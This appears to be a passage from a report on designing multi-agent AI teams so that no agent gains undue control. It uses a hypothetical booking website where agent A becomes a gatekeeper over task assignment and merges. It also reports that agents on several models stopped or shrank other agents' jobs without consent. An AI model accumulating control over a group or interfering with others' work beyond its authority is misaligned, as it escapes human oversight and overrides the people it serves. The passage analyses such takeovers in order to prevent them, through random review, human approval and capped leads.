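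The paper also proposes, but does not test, three levels of authority. On the first, only people set the mission and values. On the second, agents may propose standards and audits, which people must approve. On the third, agents run the details of coordination themselves, including "coordination parameters" and thresholds. The third level gives agents too much authority for the booking website, because A gained control through such details. Rules about who assigns and approves work should be on the second level, where people have to agree to them.

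### Which designs have faced an opponent?

Most of these experiments measured performance among agents that weren't trying to take over:

| Design | What the researchers measured | Agents that could work against the group |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed order with self-chosen roles | Quality of answers | None |
| Leads, stated priorities and a block on unread messages | Value of finished work, requests kept | None by design, but some overrode others |
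| Elected leaders | Harvest and survival | Selfish candidates that could lie in half of the runs |
| Leaders with and without a cap | Survival of the pool | A leader free to take too much |
| Visible and hidden leaders | Word use and errors found | None |
| Many proposers and evaluators | Quality and speed with faulty agents | Scripted attackers that colluded |

Jo and Park's colluding evaluators come closest to agents seeking control, because they tried to decide which answer won. But they followed a fixed script and couldn't change how the group worked. None of the six studies includes an agent that gains a role step by step, as A did.

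Choosing a design on performance alone could favour takeovers. When agents shared a budget, those running on GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Terra and Qwen 3.8 Max often stopped or shrank other agents' jobs without consent, on average 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while those running on Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it.

Removing the leader and putting nothing in its place probably creates the greatest risk that one agent will gain control. If people can state the priorities in advance, they can write them in a list and have software assign the work, which leaves little for a coordinator to do. If they can't, a visible lead with a short term and a hard cap seems safer than waiting to see which agent takes charge. A title alone won't settle who leads, though. When Anthropic named one agent CEO in its game-building groups, the results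 hardly changed.

### The booking website, organised differently

At the start of each day, the company's engineers could put the open tasks in order and attach the rule about refunds over $500 to every task it affects. When an agent finishes a task, software gives it the next one on the list. Agent A can still suggest tasks, but it no longer decides which agent does each task or which tasks wait.

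For merges, the software draws a reviewer at random from the four agents that didn't write the change. If each agent writes 10 of the week's 50 changes, A will review about 10 of them instead of 45. If a reviewer doesn't answer within an hour, the software draws another, so no agent can block a change by staying silent, and no change goes through without a review.

Suppose D's faster search function comes up for review, and everyone except A would approve it. Under the old arrangement, the function went live only if A wanted it to, so A's control over it was 1. With a random reviewer, A can stop it only if the software draws A, which happens a quarter of the time, so A's control falls to 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. If D may ask for a second reviewer after a refusal, A's control falls to zero.

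Second reviews also make it easier for bad changes to get through. If each reviewer independently misses a serious fault 10% of the time, allowing a second review after a refusal raises the chance that the fault gets through from 10% to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 19%. The company could have an engineer decide after a refusal instead, at least for changes to the payment page. It should also run automatic tests on that page, because reviewers who see only a fifth of the changes may miss conflicts that A would have noticed.

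If changes still clash too often, the company could appoint A as lead for a week, with the right to reorder tasks but not to approve merges, and give another agent the job the week after. The software would keep the full record, so the next lead wouldn't depend on A's notes.

A could still become a gatekeeper under these rules. If B, C, D and E found A's comments useful and began asking for its opinion before submitting changes, A would again decide what reached customers. The software would still draw reviewers at random, but the changes A had discouraged would never be submitted for review.
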